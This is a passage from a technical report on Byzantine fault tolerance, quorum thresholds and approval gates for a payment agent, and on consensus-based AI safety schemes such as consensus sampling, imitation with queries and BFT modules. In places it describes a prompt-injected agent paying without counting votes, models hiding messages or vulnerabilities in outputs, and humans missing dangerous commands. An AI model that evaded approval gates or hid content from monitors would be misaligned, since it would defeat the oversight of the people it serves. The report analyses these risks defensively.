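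The available ledger also grows during a network split, but it isn't safe then, because each side extends its own version and some recent payments may disappear when the split ends. A café can reasonably rely on the available ledger, while someone selling a house should wait for the payment to appear in the finalized one.

Neu and colleagues showed how to build such a protocol from existing parts. Participants run a longest-chain protocol and regularly submit snapshots of the chain to a protocol such as PBFT or HotStuff, which finalizes them. An honest participant votes only for a snapshot whose payments it already considers confirmed. The participant obtains the available ledger by adding the rest of its longest chain to the finalized ledger and removing duplicate and invalid payments.

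If ten participants are all awake, the available ledger tolerates four faulty ones on a punctual network, and the finalized ledger tolerates three on a partially synchronous one. The bound by Blum and colleagues rules out this combination for a single decision. Two ledgers make it possible because users who need an immediate answer and users who need a final one can accept different records. Flexible BFT also serves different kinds of users, but it guarantees agreement between two clients only if both have made correct assumptions. In an ebb-and-flow protocol, the finalized ledger is a prefix of the available one even if someone's assumptions are wrong.

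Combining two protocols carelessly can lose both guarantees. Gasper, the protocol then planned for Ethereum, had similar aims, but Neu and colleagues found an attack on it. A dishonest proposer sends one block to half the voters and a conflicting block to the other half. Its accomplices hold back their votes and release them to selected voters at chosen moments, so that each half keeps seeing its own chain as ahead. Neither chain gets two-thirds of the votes, so nothing becomes final, and the available chain keeps switching between the two. The attack works even when every message arrives within the permitted delay. In a large network, any fixed share of dishonest voters is enough. If they make up a tenth, they must wait about ten voting periods before they can begin.

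Ethereum's test network Medalla behaved as intended when participants were merely absent. According to *Explaining the liveness guarantee*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, only about 57% were online at launch. The chain kept growing without finalizing anything, and it finalized the waiting blocks once two-thirds were online.

### The dispute over Stellar

The payment network Stellar lets each participant, or validator, choose whose agreement it needs. A validator might require one of three particular validators and a majority of another group. Any set of validators that meets these requirements is a quorum slice for that validator, and a quorum is a set that contains a slice for each of its non-faulty members. David Mazières designed this system, called federated Byzantine agreement.

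Stellar had previously used an algorithm adapted from the payment network Ripple. Stellar wrote that this algorithm put availability ahead of agreement and so risked letting people spend the same money twice. Ripple disputed this description of its algorithm and said that validators without a quorum keep retrying until the connection returns.

Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019), of the South Korean university KAIST, then questioned the new design in *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* They asked what share of validators must fail before a system loses either safety or liveness. They proved that the share is at most one third under federated agreement and can be close to zero, depending on the slices. PBFT always achieves one third, so they concluded that federated agreement "is not superior to PBFT". Using data from January 2019, they found that all of Stellar would halt if two particular validators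 failed, about 4.5% of the 44 then active. The Stellar foundation ran both.

Their proof uses an inequality that counts the liars twice and the silent members once, the reverse of Lamport's bound, and it would wrongly rule out a quorum of six among seven. The conclusion about one third still holds, because their measure takes the smaller of the two limits, which can't exceed about a third under either inequality. The measure also explains the verdict. It is the fewest faults that can defeat a system, so it leaves out the larger quorum's much greater tolerance of liars. For a group of seven, it is three with a quorum of five but only two with a quorum of six.

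Mazières (2019), in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network*, replied that Stellar's users should choose large slices and accept more stalls, because spending money twice does far more harm than delaying payments that take days by traditional routes. He agreed that Stellar was too centralized, but said its configuration had already improved enough that no two validators could stop it. On a follow-up page, *stellar analysis*, the KAIST researchers reported that two failures might still block the network. Validators were changing their slices at the time, so the two sides may have looked at different configurations.

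Mazières also argued that Stellar recovers from a stall more easily than PBFT. A closed group like PBFT's interprets all votes using one list of members, so to remove dead members it must agree on a new list, which a stalled group can't do. In Stellar, each administrator can drop a dead validator from their own slices without anyone's permission. But changing slices doesn't repair a contradiction, because two people may already have handed over goods for the same money.

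This reply holds if the administrators can establish that the missing validators have stopped. Mazières told them to rule out a serious software bug or an attack that isolates validators before changing anything. Suppose that seven validators need six votes, and a network failure separates four of them from the other three. Neither side can decide, so the ledgers stay consistent. If each side then assumes that the other is dead and drops it, both can form their own quorums and record conflicting payments, which the six-vote requirement had prevented. The administrators therefore need a way to talk to each other outside the network, and Mazières pointed them to a shared chat channel.

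Validators that keep answering but misbehave are harder to deal with. Losa reported in *On the Liveness Properties of the Stellar Consensus Protocol* that the protocol is not live under eventual synchrony if some validators are malicious. Mazières promised decisions only after such validators stop sending messages or others remove them from their configurations, which requires identifying them first.

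The advantage over closed groups is also smaller when one organization runs every server, because it can shut them all down and install a new list by hand, after the same check that the missing servers are really dead. Stellar's flexibility matters most when nobody has that authority. Even then, it helps only if the application can tolerate waiting for administrators to act. An hour's halt does little harm to a transfer that would otherwise take days, but an order to freeze a stolen account may be useless an hour later.

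## How many approvals a single agent needs

The protocols described so far keep several members' decisions consistent. The payment agent has seven advisors, but it alone decides whether to pay, so no other decision can contradict its own. As long as the agent works correctly, it only has to count votes, which is an easier problem than consensus.

Lamport and colleagues needed more than 3f generals because a traitor could tell different generals different things. An advisor that votes only to the agent can't do this. It might send an approval and then a rejection, but the agent can count only the first vote from each advisor. The ring argument doesn't apply either, because its contradiction comes from two loyal lieutenants who have to act alike.

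The FLP theorem doesn't automatically apply here. In its proof, one participant goes silent after receiving a crucial message, and the others still have to decide. With a single agent, every vote goes to that agent, and nobody has to decide without it. If it crashes, the payment doesn't go out. If k is 5 and all five honest advisors approve, their approvals eventually arrive, and the agent makes the payment regardless of their order.

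*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) used this difference to design a system that needs fewer servers. One cluster of servers puts requests in order and another carries them out. The first cluster has to agree on the order, so it needs seven servers to tolerate two faulty ones. The second needs only five to tolerate two, because its working servers all compute the same result and the client accepts any result that three of the five report.

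None of this helps if the agent is faulty. A malicious instruction hidden in an invoice could make the agent pay without counting the votes, so a separate gate should count them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a gate that, according to its *How Multi-party approval works*, holds the requested operation, collects the votes and carries out the operation itself once enough people approve. Each vote must also name the exact payment, or a hijacked agent could show advisors different payments and add up their approvals.

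The three approval rules below and the calculations for the payment agent are this report's own derivations. They assume that the vote counter is trustworthy and that at most f advisors are faulty.

### At least one honest approval

Faulty advisors shouldn't be able to approve a payment by themselves. If at most f are faulty, any f + 1 approvals include an honest one. The threshold also can't exceed n − f, or the faulty advisors could block every payment by staying silent. Therefore

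$$f + 1 \le k \le n - f.$$

Such a k exists only if n > 2f. With seven advisors and f = 2, the agent can require three, four or five approvals. Five advisors would be enough if the agent required three approvals.

The limits on lying and silence can again differ. A payment has at least one honest approval as long as no more than k − 1 advisors lie, and it can still go through if up to n − k stay silent. These limits add up to n − 1, so tolerating one more liar means tolerating one fewer silent advisor. With seven advisors, the agent tolerates four liars or two silent advisors when k = 5, and five liars or one silent advisor when k = 6. In a consensus group, n must exceed the number of liars tolerated plus twice the number of silent members tolerated, so tolerating one more silent member means tolerating two fewer liars. The agent gives up only one because it makes a single count, so there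 is no second quorum that must overlap with the first.

AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two. These are the smallest values that satisfy the rule for f = 1. AWS also recommends setting the threshold below the total number of approvers, so one missing person can't block every request.

However, one honest approval is weak protection. With k = 3, two liars and one mistaken honest advisor can approve a payment that the other four honest advisors reject.

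### Approval by most of the honest advisors

A stricter agent pays only if more than half of the honest advisors approve. Up to f of the k approvals may come from faulty advisors, which leaves at least k − f from honest ones. If f advisors are faulty, there are n − f honest advisors, so the agent needs

$$k - f > \frac{n - f}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad 2k > n + f.$$

If fewer than f advisors are faulty, the same threshold is more than enough. Combining k > 2f with k ≤ n − f gives n > 3f, which is also the bound for Byzantine consensus, even though the advisors aren't trying to reach consensus. The bound applies here because most of the advisors who approve a payment must be honest, and the honest advisors must be able to approve a payment without the faulty ones.

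For n = 7 and f = 2, the first condition requires k to be at least 5 and the second at most 5, so k must be 5. Five approvals include at least three from the five honest advisors. With six advisors, k would have to be at least 5 and at most 4, so no threshold works. If the agent accepts four approvals, two may come from liars, and the four honest advisors may be split two against two. If it requires five, two silent advisors can block every payment.

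The condition 2k > n + f is also the overlap condition for quorums. If each honest advisor approves only one of two conflicting payments, the payments can't both get k approvals, because each would need a majority of the honest advisors. This matters when the agent isn't the only one asking for approvals.

### A veto for every honest advisor

If any honest objection must stop a payment, the agent needs approval from all n advisors (k = n). With seven advisors and k = 6, six could approve a payment despite the seventh's objection. But with k = 7, a single silent or hostile advisor also stops every payment.

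| Advisors (n) | Approvals required (k) | Fewest honest approvals if two advisors lie | Can two silent advisors block a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 of 5 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 2 of 5 | No |
| 7 | 5 | 3 of 5 | No |
| 7 | 6 | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 7 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 2 of 4 | No |
| 6 | 5 | 3 of 4 | Yes |

An agent that only counts approvals has to treat an objection the same as silence, because both leave it one approval short. *Admin action approvals*, a documentation page from the crypto wallet software company Dynamic, describes a system that treats them differently. One denial rejects a request immediately, however many approvals it already has. An approver who doesn't respond won't block the request as long as enough others approve.

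This removes the problem of silence, but it creates a problem of timing, and a hostile advisor can still veto everything. Suppose the payment agent needs five approvals and allows vetoes. If five advisors approve within a minute and the sixth objects a minute later, the agent has already sent the money. For every honest objection to count, the agent must wait as long as an objection could take to arrive, so it needs a known limit on delay.

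### Reading facts that may be out of date

So far, the advisors have judged each payment afresh. Other questions have a stored answer, such as a supplier's current bank account number. Honest servers can give different answers to these questions if some missed an update.

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) works out how many servers a client needs in this case. To update a value, a client sends the new value and a new timestamp to servers until a quorum has acknowledged the update. To read the value, a client collects answers from a quorum. The two quorums may differ, so they must overlap enough for the reader to recognize the latest value.

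Suppose there are seven servers, two of them faulty, and the quorum is five. The supplier's new account number reaches servers 1 to 5, and the agent later reads from servers 3 to 7. If servers 4 and 5 are the faulty ones, only server 3 reports the new number. Servers 6 and 7 report the old one, and servers 4 and 5 can return a false third number with a later timestamp than the new one.

The person who made the update can solve this problem by signing the number and its timestamp together. Faulty servers then can't sign an invented number or make an old one look new, so the agent takes the latest number with a valid signature, which comes from server 3. The overlap needs only one correct server, and Malkhi and Reiter proved that this is possible exactly when n > 3f.

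Without signatures, the agent should accept a number only if at least f + 1 servers report it, which guarantees that at least one of them is correct. Any two quorums must therefore share at least 2f + 1 servers, so that f + 1 are correct even if f are faulty. This is possible exactly when n > 4f, so tolerating two faulty servers requires at least nine servers. With quorums of seven out of nine, any two share at least five servers, at least three of which are correct.

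These reads work even if messages can take arbitrarily long, because the agent only has to learn a value that somebody else has chosen. However, an unsigned read may fail if it happens during an update, and the agent then has to try again.

Malkhi and Reiter also allowed for groups of servers that fail together. The designer lists the sets of servers that could fail at once, such as all those with the same operating system, instead of choosing a single number f. The client then accepts an unsigned value only if no single set contains all the servers that reported it. The payment agent could likewise list the sets of advisors that might err together, and act only if no single set contains all the advisors that approved.

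### When the agent does face consensus

A company might keep a second copy of the agent in case the first one fails. If the first copy collects five approvals and then stops responding, the second can't tell whether the first has already paid.

In *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2004), Gray and Lamport analysed the same problem in two-phase commit, a standard database protocol. A single coordinator asks every participant whether it is ready and commits the transaction only if all of them are, so k = n. If a participant doesn't answer in time, the coordinator aborts. But if the coordinator fails after everyone has answered, the participants are stuck in the "window of vulnerability" that Fischer and colleagues described.

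Replacing a coordinator that seems to have failed can leave two giving orders, because the old one may only have been slow. Gray and Lamport point out that preventing this is as hard as the original problem. Their solution uses the Paxos consensus protocol to spread the coordinator's job over 2F + 1 machines, which can continue after F crash. Two-phase commit is the special case with F = 0.

The payment company has a simpler option if its bank accepts only one payment per invoice number. The bank then makes the final decision alone, and a second attempt to pay the same invoice does no harm. This doesn't determine which of two different payments should go out when the account can't cover both.

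*The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) showed that the need for consensus depends on how many parties can spend from an account. If an account has one owner, the owner decides the order of its payments and everyone else only checks them. If it has several owners, they need consensus among themselves, but not with the rest of the network.

The proof uses a shared account to reach consensus. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 share an account containing $6. Each first writes down the decision it proposes. Agent 1 then tries to withdraw $5, agent 2 tries to withdraw $4, and agent 3 tries to withdraw $3. Any two of these withdrawals add up to more than $6, so only the first one processed can succeed. The remaining balance of $1, $2 or $3 identifies the agent that made the withdrawal, and all three adopt that agent's proposal. An account that never allows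 overspending and always responds to its owners' requests would therefore solve consensus, which FLP rules out for deterministic protocols on an asynchronous network if one agent may crash.

The owners may use any method to agree. *CryptoConcurrency* (2022) mentions "a phone call" between two people who share an account. But it assumes that the owners trust each other. If one is corrupt, the others lose their guarantees too.

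Requiring five of seven approvals prevents two conflicting payments from both going through, but it doesn't guarantee that either will. Suppose agent A asks to pay supplier X and agent B asks to pay supplier Y with the same money. Each honest advisor approves whichever request reaches it first. If four approve X and three approve Y, neither agent has five approvals, even though no advisor is faulty.

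The advisors can't simply change their votes. Before an advisor switches from X to Y, it has to know that A won't still pay using the advisor's old approval for X, perhaps together with approvals from two faulty advisors who vote for both X and Y. When A may be silent or slow, finding this out requires consensus again.

The blockchain Sui had this problem. Each validator that signed a transaction locked the objects involved, such as coins, to that transaction. Sui's *Object and Package Versioning* explains that if f + 1 validators signed one transaction and a different f + 1 signed a conflicting one, neither could get enough signatures. The objects then stayed locked until the end of the roughly 24-hour epoch. According to *Sui Lutris* (2023), the cause was often a badly configured wallet that sent a request again. The paper adds that other systems of this kind locked the objects forever.

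*Stingray* (Sridhar, Sonnino and Kokoris-Kogias, 2025) proposed using consensus only when such a conflict occurs, which would reduce the wait to about the time one consensus decision takes. Sui has since changed its rules. Sui's *Epochs and Reconfiguration* says that validators now lock objects only after consensus has ordered the transactions, so the first one succeeds and the others fail.

Payments from the same account don't always conflict, though. Sridhar and colleagues let validators approve several at once, as long as each validator stays within its own spending limit. Users can spend about half of an account's balance this way before the validators have to update their limits, and the update doesn't need consensus either.

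The same idea works for seven advisors with k = 5. If an account contains $1,000 and each honest advisor approves at most $600 in total, the five honest advisors' approvals add up to at most $3,000. Every dollar paid out needs approval from at least three of them, so at most $1,000 can leave the account, even if the two faulty advisors approve everything. Several copies of the agent could share the account under this rule without communicating.

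The advisors also need consensus if they have to agree before they answer, for example to give the agent a joint verdict or because each must freeze the same account. Each advisor then makes its own decision, and a faulty one can tell different things to different advisors. The agent avoids the need for consensus if it collects individual votes and the advisors never have to act on the result.

### Deadlines

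With k = 5, the agent stalls if four advisors approve, one rejects and two never reply. No other way of counting approvals can prevent this without a deadline. If both silent advisors are faulty, the agent must eventually refuse without hearing from them. But it should wait and pay if the advisor who rejected the payment is faulty, at least one silent advisor is honest but slow, and all the honest advisors are going to approve. The agent receives the same messages in both cases until after it has refused, so it can't tell whether to wait.

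If an agent without a clock needs k approvals from n advisors, up to f of whom may be faulty, it can avoid stalls only if k ≤ n − 2f. With seven advisors and f = 2, it can require at most three approvals. The agent waits for five votes, which must eventually arrive. It pays if at least three are approvals and otherwise refuses. If all five honest advisors approve, at most two of the votes it receives are rejections, so it pays.

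If k must also be at least f + 1, then n > 3f. If most honest advisors have to approve, the same calculation gives n > 5f, so the agent needs eleven advisors to tolerate two faulty ones, with k = 7. Yin and colleagues needed only 2g + 1 servers to carry out requests because their working servers never disagree. Honest advisors may disagree about a payment, so the agent needs the extra advisors to handle split votes.

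Setting a deadline is usually easier than adding four more advisors. Approvers in the AWS service have 24 hours to respond, and *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* says that "non-responses from approvers count as rejections". Every stall therefore becomes a refusal, but late votes can still defeat a payment that every honest advisor supports.

Refusing by default helps only when doing nothing is safe, and it isn't safe for urgent requests such as freezing a stolen account. AWS (2025) uses approval teams to control access to protected backups after a customer has lost its account, perhaps to an attacker. Refusing access then leaves the customer without its data.

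For urgent protective actions, a designer can reverse the default, so that the agent acts at the deadline unless enough advisors object. If three of the seven must object to stop the action, two hostile advisors can't stop it by themselves, but any three of the five honest ones can. However, late objections count as consent, so an attacker who can delay messages could make the agent freeze an account that every honest advisor wanted to leave open. This default therefore suits only actions that are easy to undo.

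A hostile advisor can block a payment by staying silent until the deadline passes. With k = 7, one hostile advisor can force a refusal every time. With k = 5, two hostile advisors can force one if a single honest advisor is absent or objects. If the agent had nine advisors and required six approvals, it would still have an honest majority behind every payment, and it could pay when two advisors were hostile and one honest advisor was absent.

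AWS labels an approver inactive after two or more sessions without a response. Since March 2026, administrators have also been able to run test approvals to find people who don't answer (AWS, *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). These checks should find people who have left the company or stopped reading their email, but not an attacker who answers the tests and goes silent when an important request arrives.

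### Retries

An agent can try again after a refusal, which helps if an honest advisor was late. But every retry gives the advisors another chance to approve a bad payment by mistake. The three rules limit what faulty advisors can do, but they don't protect against errors by honest ones.

Suppose that all seven advisors are honest, but each wrongly approves a bad payment 10% of the time, independently of the others and of its earlier votes. The probability that at least five approve it is

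$$21(0.1)^5(0.9)^2 + 7(0.1)^6(0.9) + (0.1)^7 \approx 0.018\%.$$

About one request in 5,700 to make the bad payment gets five approvals. If the agent submits it 1,000 times, it has about a 16% chance of getting five approvals at least once.

| Approvals required | Wrong approval on one attempt | At least one in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | Almost 100% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 93% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 16% |
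| 6 | 0.00064% | 0.64% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

Faulty advisors make retries much more dangerous. If two of the seven approve everything, a bad payment reaches k = 5 when just three of the five honest advisors approve it by mistake. The probability of approving a bad payment rises from 0.018% to 0.86% per attempt, and is about 58% over 100 attempts.

The assumed error rate is realistic for some automated checks but far too optimistic for tired people. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and wrongly allowed 11%.

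If seven people each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands independently, at least five would approve such a command about 94% of the time. Even requiring all seven to approve would let through 36%. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent that keeps asking therefore gets more chances at approval and may also make the people it asks less careful.

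The agent must not carry approvals over from one attempt to the next. After ten attempts, an advisor with a 10% error rate has a 65% chance of having approved the bad payment at least once. If the agent adds up approvals from all ten attempts, it has about a 54% chance of reaching five. If it starts each count from zero, the chance over all ten attempts is 0.18%.

A limit on retries keeps these numbers small. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, then asks a person what to do, or ends the process if nobody is there. The limit counts all blocked actions, so the agent can't reset it by rewording a request. With the seven advisors and k = 5, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts at a bad payment succeeds would be about 0.35%.

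A retry can also make the agent pay twice. Suppose it gives up on a request after an hour, submits the same payment as a new request, and then receives the missing approvals for both. For a similar reason, Sui's earlier documentation advised users to assume that a transaction may have gone through if the network hadn't clearly accepted or rejected it. The agent should therefore cancel the old request before it submits a new one, and give every attempt the same invoice number so that the bank pays only once.

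## Guarantees proposed for AI systems that act only on agreement

The payment agent's advisors approve or reject a payment that somebody else has chosen. In other designs, a group of models also chooses the action, and the system acts only where they agree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to pick an output that several models could plausibly have produced. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that imitates a person and asks that person for help when its predictions conflict. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes that several AI modules agree through a protocol such as PBFT before the system acts.

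| Proposal | What it limits or rules out | What should eventually happen | On disagreement | Assumption about the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | A high chance of unsafe output | An output or a refusal, after a fixed number of rounds | It refuses | At least s of the n models are safe |
| Imitation with queries | A high chance of events that the person would almost never cause | Queries become rare | It asks the person | One model predicts the person correctly |
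| Byzantine architecture | Different decisions by working modules | A decision, once messages arrive on time | It tries another leader | At most f of 3f + 1 modules are faulty |

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues address harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a credit card number hidden in an image or a vulnerability planted in a long program. A panel of advisors could approve either one. Consensus sampling instead compares how likely each model was to produce the output. A model that hides a message in an image gives that image a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

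Suppose that at least s of the n models are safe, meaning that they rarely produce unsafe outputs. Nobody has to know which models these are, or even define "unsafe". The algorithm runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability with which each of the n models would have produced that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all n, and accept the output with the resulting probability.

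If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. Abstaining is a refusal, so the algorithm never stalls.

For example, suppose three models choose which account to pay, with s = 2. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 always chooses account X, which belongs to a fraudster.

| Account | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
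| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 33.3% | 60% |
| B | 39% | 59% | 0% | 19.5% | 32.7% | 60% |
| X | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% | 34% | 3% |

A system that followed a random model would pay the fraudster 34% of the time. One round of consensus sampling does so 1% of the time, because it proposes X with probability 34% and then accepts it with probability 3%. In general, the chance that a round ends with a particular output equals the average of the s lowest probabilities for it. A faulty model can reduce this average but can't raise it above the average for the s safe models. Over R rounds, therefore,

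$$\text{risk} \le R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}.$$

Let Z be the chance that a single round accepts something, which is 20% + 19.5% + 1% = 40.5% in the example. The algorithm abstains with probability

$$(1-Z)^R.$$

| Rounds (R) | Pays the fraudster | Upper limit from the theorem | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.6% |

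The limit on risk holds even if only one model is safe and s = 1. But a single faulty model can then force the algorithm to abstain every time, by giving probability zero to everything the others might produce. To limit abstention, Kalai and colleagues need a safe majority, which means n > 2f, and the safe models must also overlap. The overlap Δ is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to that output. The algorithm then abstains with probability at most

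$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)^R.$$

With three models, s = 2 and an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9 to the power R. Getting it below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the limit on risk is then 44 times the safe models' own risk.

In a small test, one of three image sources hid a made-up 20-digit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one of these pictures. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when run for one round and on none when run for four. But the source that hid the numbers was easy to catch because it assigned probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to every other picture.

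With long texts, small differences in wording and punctuation accumulate, so two safe models may have almost no overlap, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains. Short, constrained answers overlap more, so the method suits approving or rejecting a payment better than drafting a contract.

Retrying after an abstention adds rounds, which can be dangerous. Suppose model 1 chooses A 99% of the time, model 2 chooses B 99% of the time, and both otherwise choose X. Model 3 still always chooses X. The two lowest probabilities are zero for both A and B, so the algorithm can accept only X. It pays the fraudster 1% of the time with one round and 63% of the time with 100 rounds, and otherwise abstains.

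### Attempts to avoid abstaining

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless removed abstention in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, because they wanted a group of models to have both liveness and safety guarantees. If every round fails, their algorithm takes the s rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability from the n − s models that favour it most.

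In the last example, this rule returns X whenever any round has proposed it, which happens 87% of the time within five rounds. In their proof, Cui and colleagues add a term of at most (1 − Z)^R to the limit on risk, which they treat as negligible. With Z = 0.01, however, (1 − Z)^R is still 95% after five rounds.

Their experiments show the same trade-off. The "safe rate", the share of requests for which a safe model produced the returned response, was 20% with consensus sampling and 83% with their algorithm. But abstentions lower this rate, and consensus sampling abstained on 72% of requests. Unsafe models therefore produced the response to about 8% of requests with consensus sampling and 17% with their algorithm.

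Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, look for agreement on each token, the small unit of text that a language model generates at each step. They give every possible next token the lowest probability that any model gives it, then scale these probabilities up so that they add to 1. The system can continue after a disagreement over a single word, but the scaling also raises the probability of tokens to which the safe models gave low probabilities.

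One experiment compared several rules on 80 requests for medical advice, using four models, some of them trained on bad advice. With one such model, consensus sampling returned two answers when s was 1 and 78 when s was 3, one of them bad. A token rule that required support from three of the four models gave one bad answer with one such model, 13 with two, and 36 with three, which were enough to form a quorum by themselves.

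Another rule changed the original model's probabilities only where all four models had moved in the same direction. It gave three or four bad answers in every case. Like a default refusal, the rule works only if its fallback, the original model, is acceptable.

### Asking a person

The probability left over from disagreement is the probability that Cohen and colleagues' agent, the imitator, asks for help. The imitator learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would. It starts with a weighted list of possible models of her behaviour and adjusts the weights whenever it sees her choose. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.

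Suppose three leading models predict that she would approve a payment with probabilities of 70%, 60% and 20%. The imitator approves it without asking with probability 20%, the lowest of the three. Their predictions for rejection are 30%, 40% and 80%, so it rejects the payment with probability 30%. With the remaining probability of 50%, it asks her to decide.

As long as the correct model is among the leading ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the person it imitates would be to take it. This holds however bad the other models are, even if one predicts her perfectly for a year and then recommends paying a fraudster.

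In consensus sampling with s = 1, one faulty model can block every output. A faulty model of the demonstrator can't do this forever, because her answers reduce the weight of models that predict her badly. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks at step t, |A| the number of possible actions, and w the correct model's initial weight. Cohen and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

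The sum is finite, so the probability of a query must approach zero, but the total number of queries can still grow without bound. If $\theta_t$ is 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes is finite, but the imitator makes about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

A smaller α makes the imitator safer, because the correct model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, but it also greatly raises the limit on queries. In a toy simulation, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, using 531,441 possible models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. It made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the right side of the inequality is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem by itself gives no useful limit for a run of this length.

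In the discussion of Cohen's post about the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case that requires very many queries. Suppose there are 1,000 models, only one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions. At each decision, one model disagrees with the other 999. The model that disagrees is usually wrong, but on one occasion it is the correct model, and following the others would cause a catastrophe. The agent doesn't know which occasion this is, so it has to ask every time. Cohen accepted the conclusion but thought the situation implausible, because ordinary observations should quickly eliminate most wrong models.

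Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for a person who always makes the same choice in the same situation. If malicious models have total weight at most ε and the correct model has weight at least δ, the algorithm needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ queries. Christiano replied that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) later disputed several arguments that an advanced imitator would threaten humanity, including the argument that it would be deceptive.

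Asking prevents a stall only if somebody answers. In the theorem, the demonstrator answers every query within the same step. If she is asleep, the payment agent must again choose between waiting and refusing by default. Christiano also asked whether many cautious systems might block at the same time. If 500 copies of the agent learned from the same person, a new type of invoice could make all of them ask her at once.

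The demonstrator also has to be reliable, because her behaviour is the standard of safety. Cohen and colleagues proved that an event she would almost never cause remains unlikely when the imitator acts, although their upper limit on its probability falls slowly as the event becomes rarer. If she often approves fraudulent payments, the theorem doesn't stop the imitator from doing the same. In Anthropic's Claude Code experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

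The theorems also require the list to include an exactly correct model of her, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many settings. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead study an agent that applies a mentor's answers to similar situations. They proved that, even when some mistakes are permanent, the agent's queries per step and its losses per step, compared with a standard of good performance, can both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

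### A Byzantine protocol for AI modules

The architecture by deVadoss and Artzt runs 3f + 1 AI modules on the same input to tolerate f faulty ones, so tolerating one faulty module takes four modules. The modules run in isolation and preferably differ in design, training data and supplier. They can use PBFT to agree on an action, and a supervisor can restart any module that the others often outvote.

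For five modules with f = 1, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting once "at least 3 (or 4) modules" agree, but the overlap rule for quorums requires four.

Some of their examples don't need consensus. In a self-driving car, a central controller collects the votes and acts alone, like the payment agent, so PBFT's extra messages add delay without making the count safer. In a swarm of drones, each drone acts on its own decision, so the classical consensus problem does arise.

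Unlike PBFT's participants, AI modules can disagree about the right action even when all of them work correctly. If four modules propose braking, continuing, swerving left and swerving right, no action gets the three votes it needs. Changing the leader doesn't help if each module votes only for the action it ranks highest, so the car reaches no decision. In experiments reported in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language models failed mostly by not reaching a decision, and less often by adopting a corrupted value.

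Agreement is easier to reach on tasks with a checkable answer. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents kept reaching consensus on school mathematics problems when six of seven were malicious. A model can work out such an answer for itself, while a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, so this result doesn't refute the rule that n must exceed 3f.

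In deVadoss and Artzt's example of a car, four of five modules recognize a plastic bag on the road and the fifth misclassifies it as a person. The majority overrules the fifth module's vote to brake, and the car drives on. If the object were a person and only the fifth module detected it, the votes would be the same and the car would still drive on. This is Christiano's problem of the lone dissenter. DeVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a high threshold can miss a hazard that only one specialized module detects. Refusing to act by default doesn't solve the problem either, because a car that doesn't brake keeps moving.

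They also state that the theory assumes independent faults, but the theorems allow up to f participants to fail together or conspire. Independence matters when a designer estimates f. If four modules each err independently in 5% of cases, two or more are wrong in only 1.4% of cases. If they always err together, all four are wrong in 5% of cases, and the group is no safer than one module.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that common weights, data and training could make AI models' mistakes more correlated than people's. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), unanimous answers from four models of different families were correct 99.5% of the time on one set of mathematics problems but only 77% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a bad decision shared by all the modules passes any vote.

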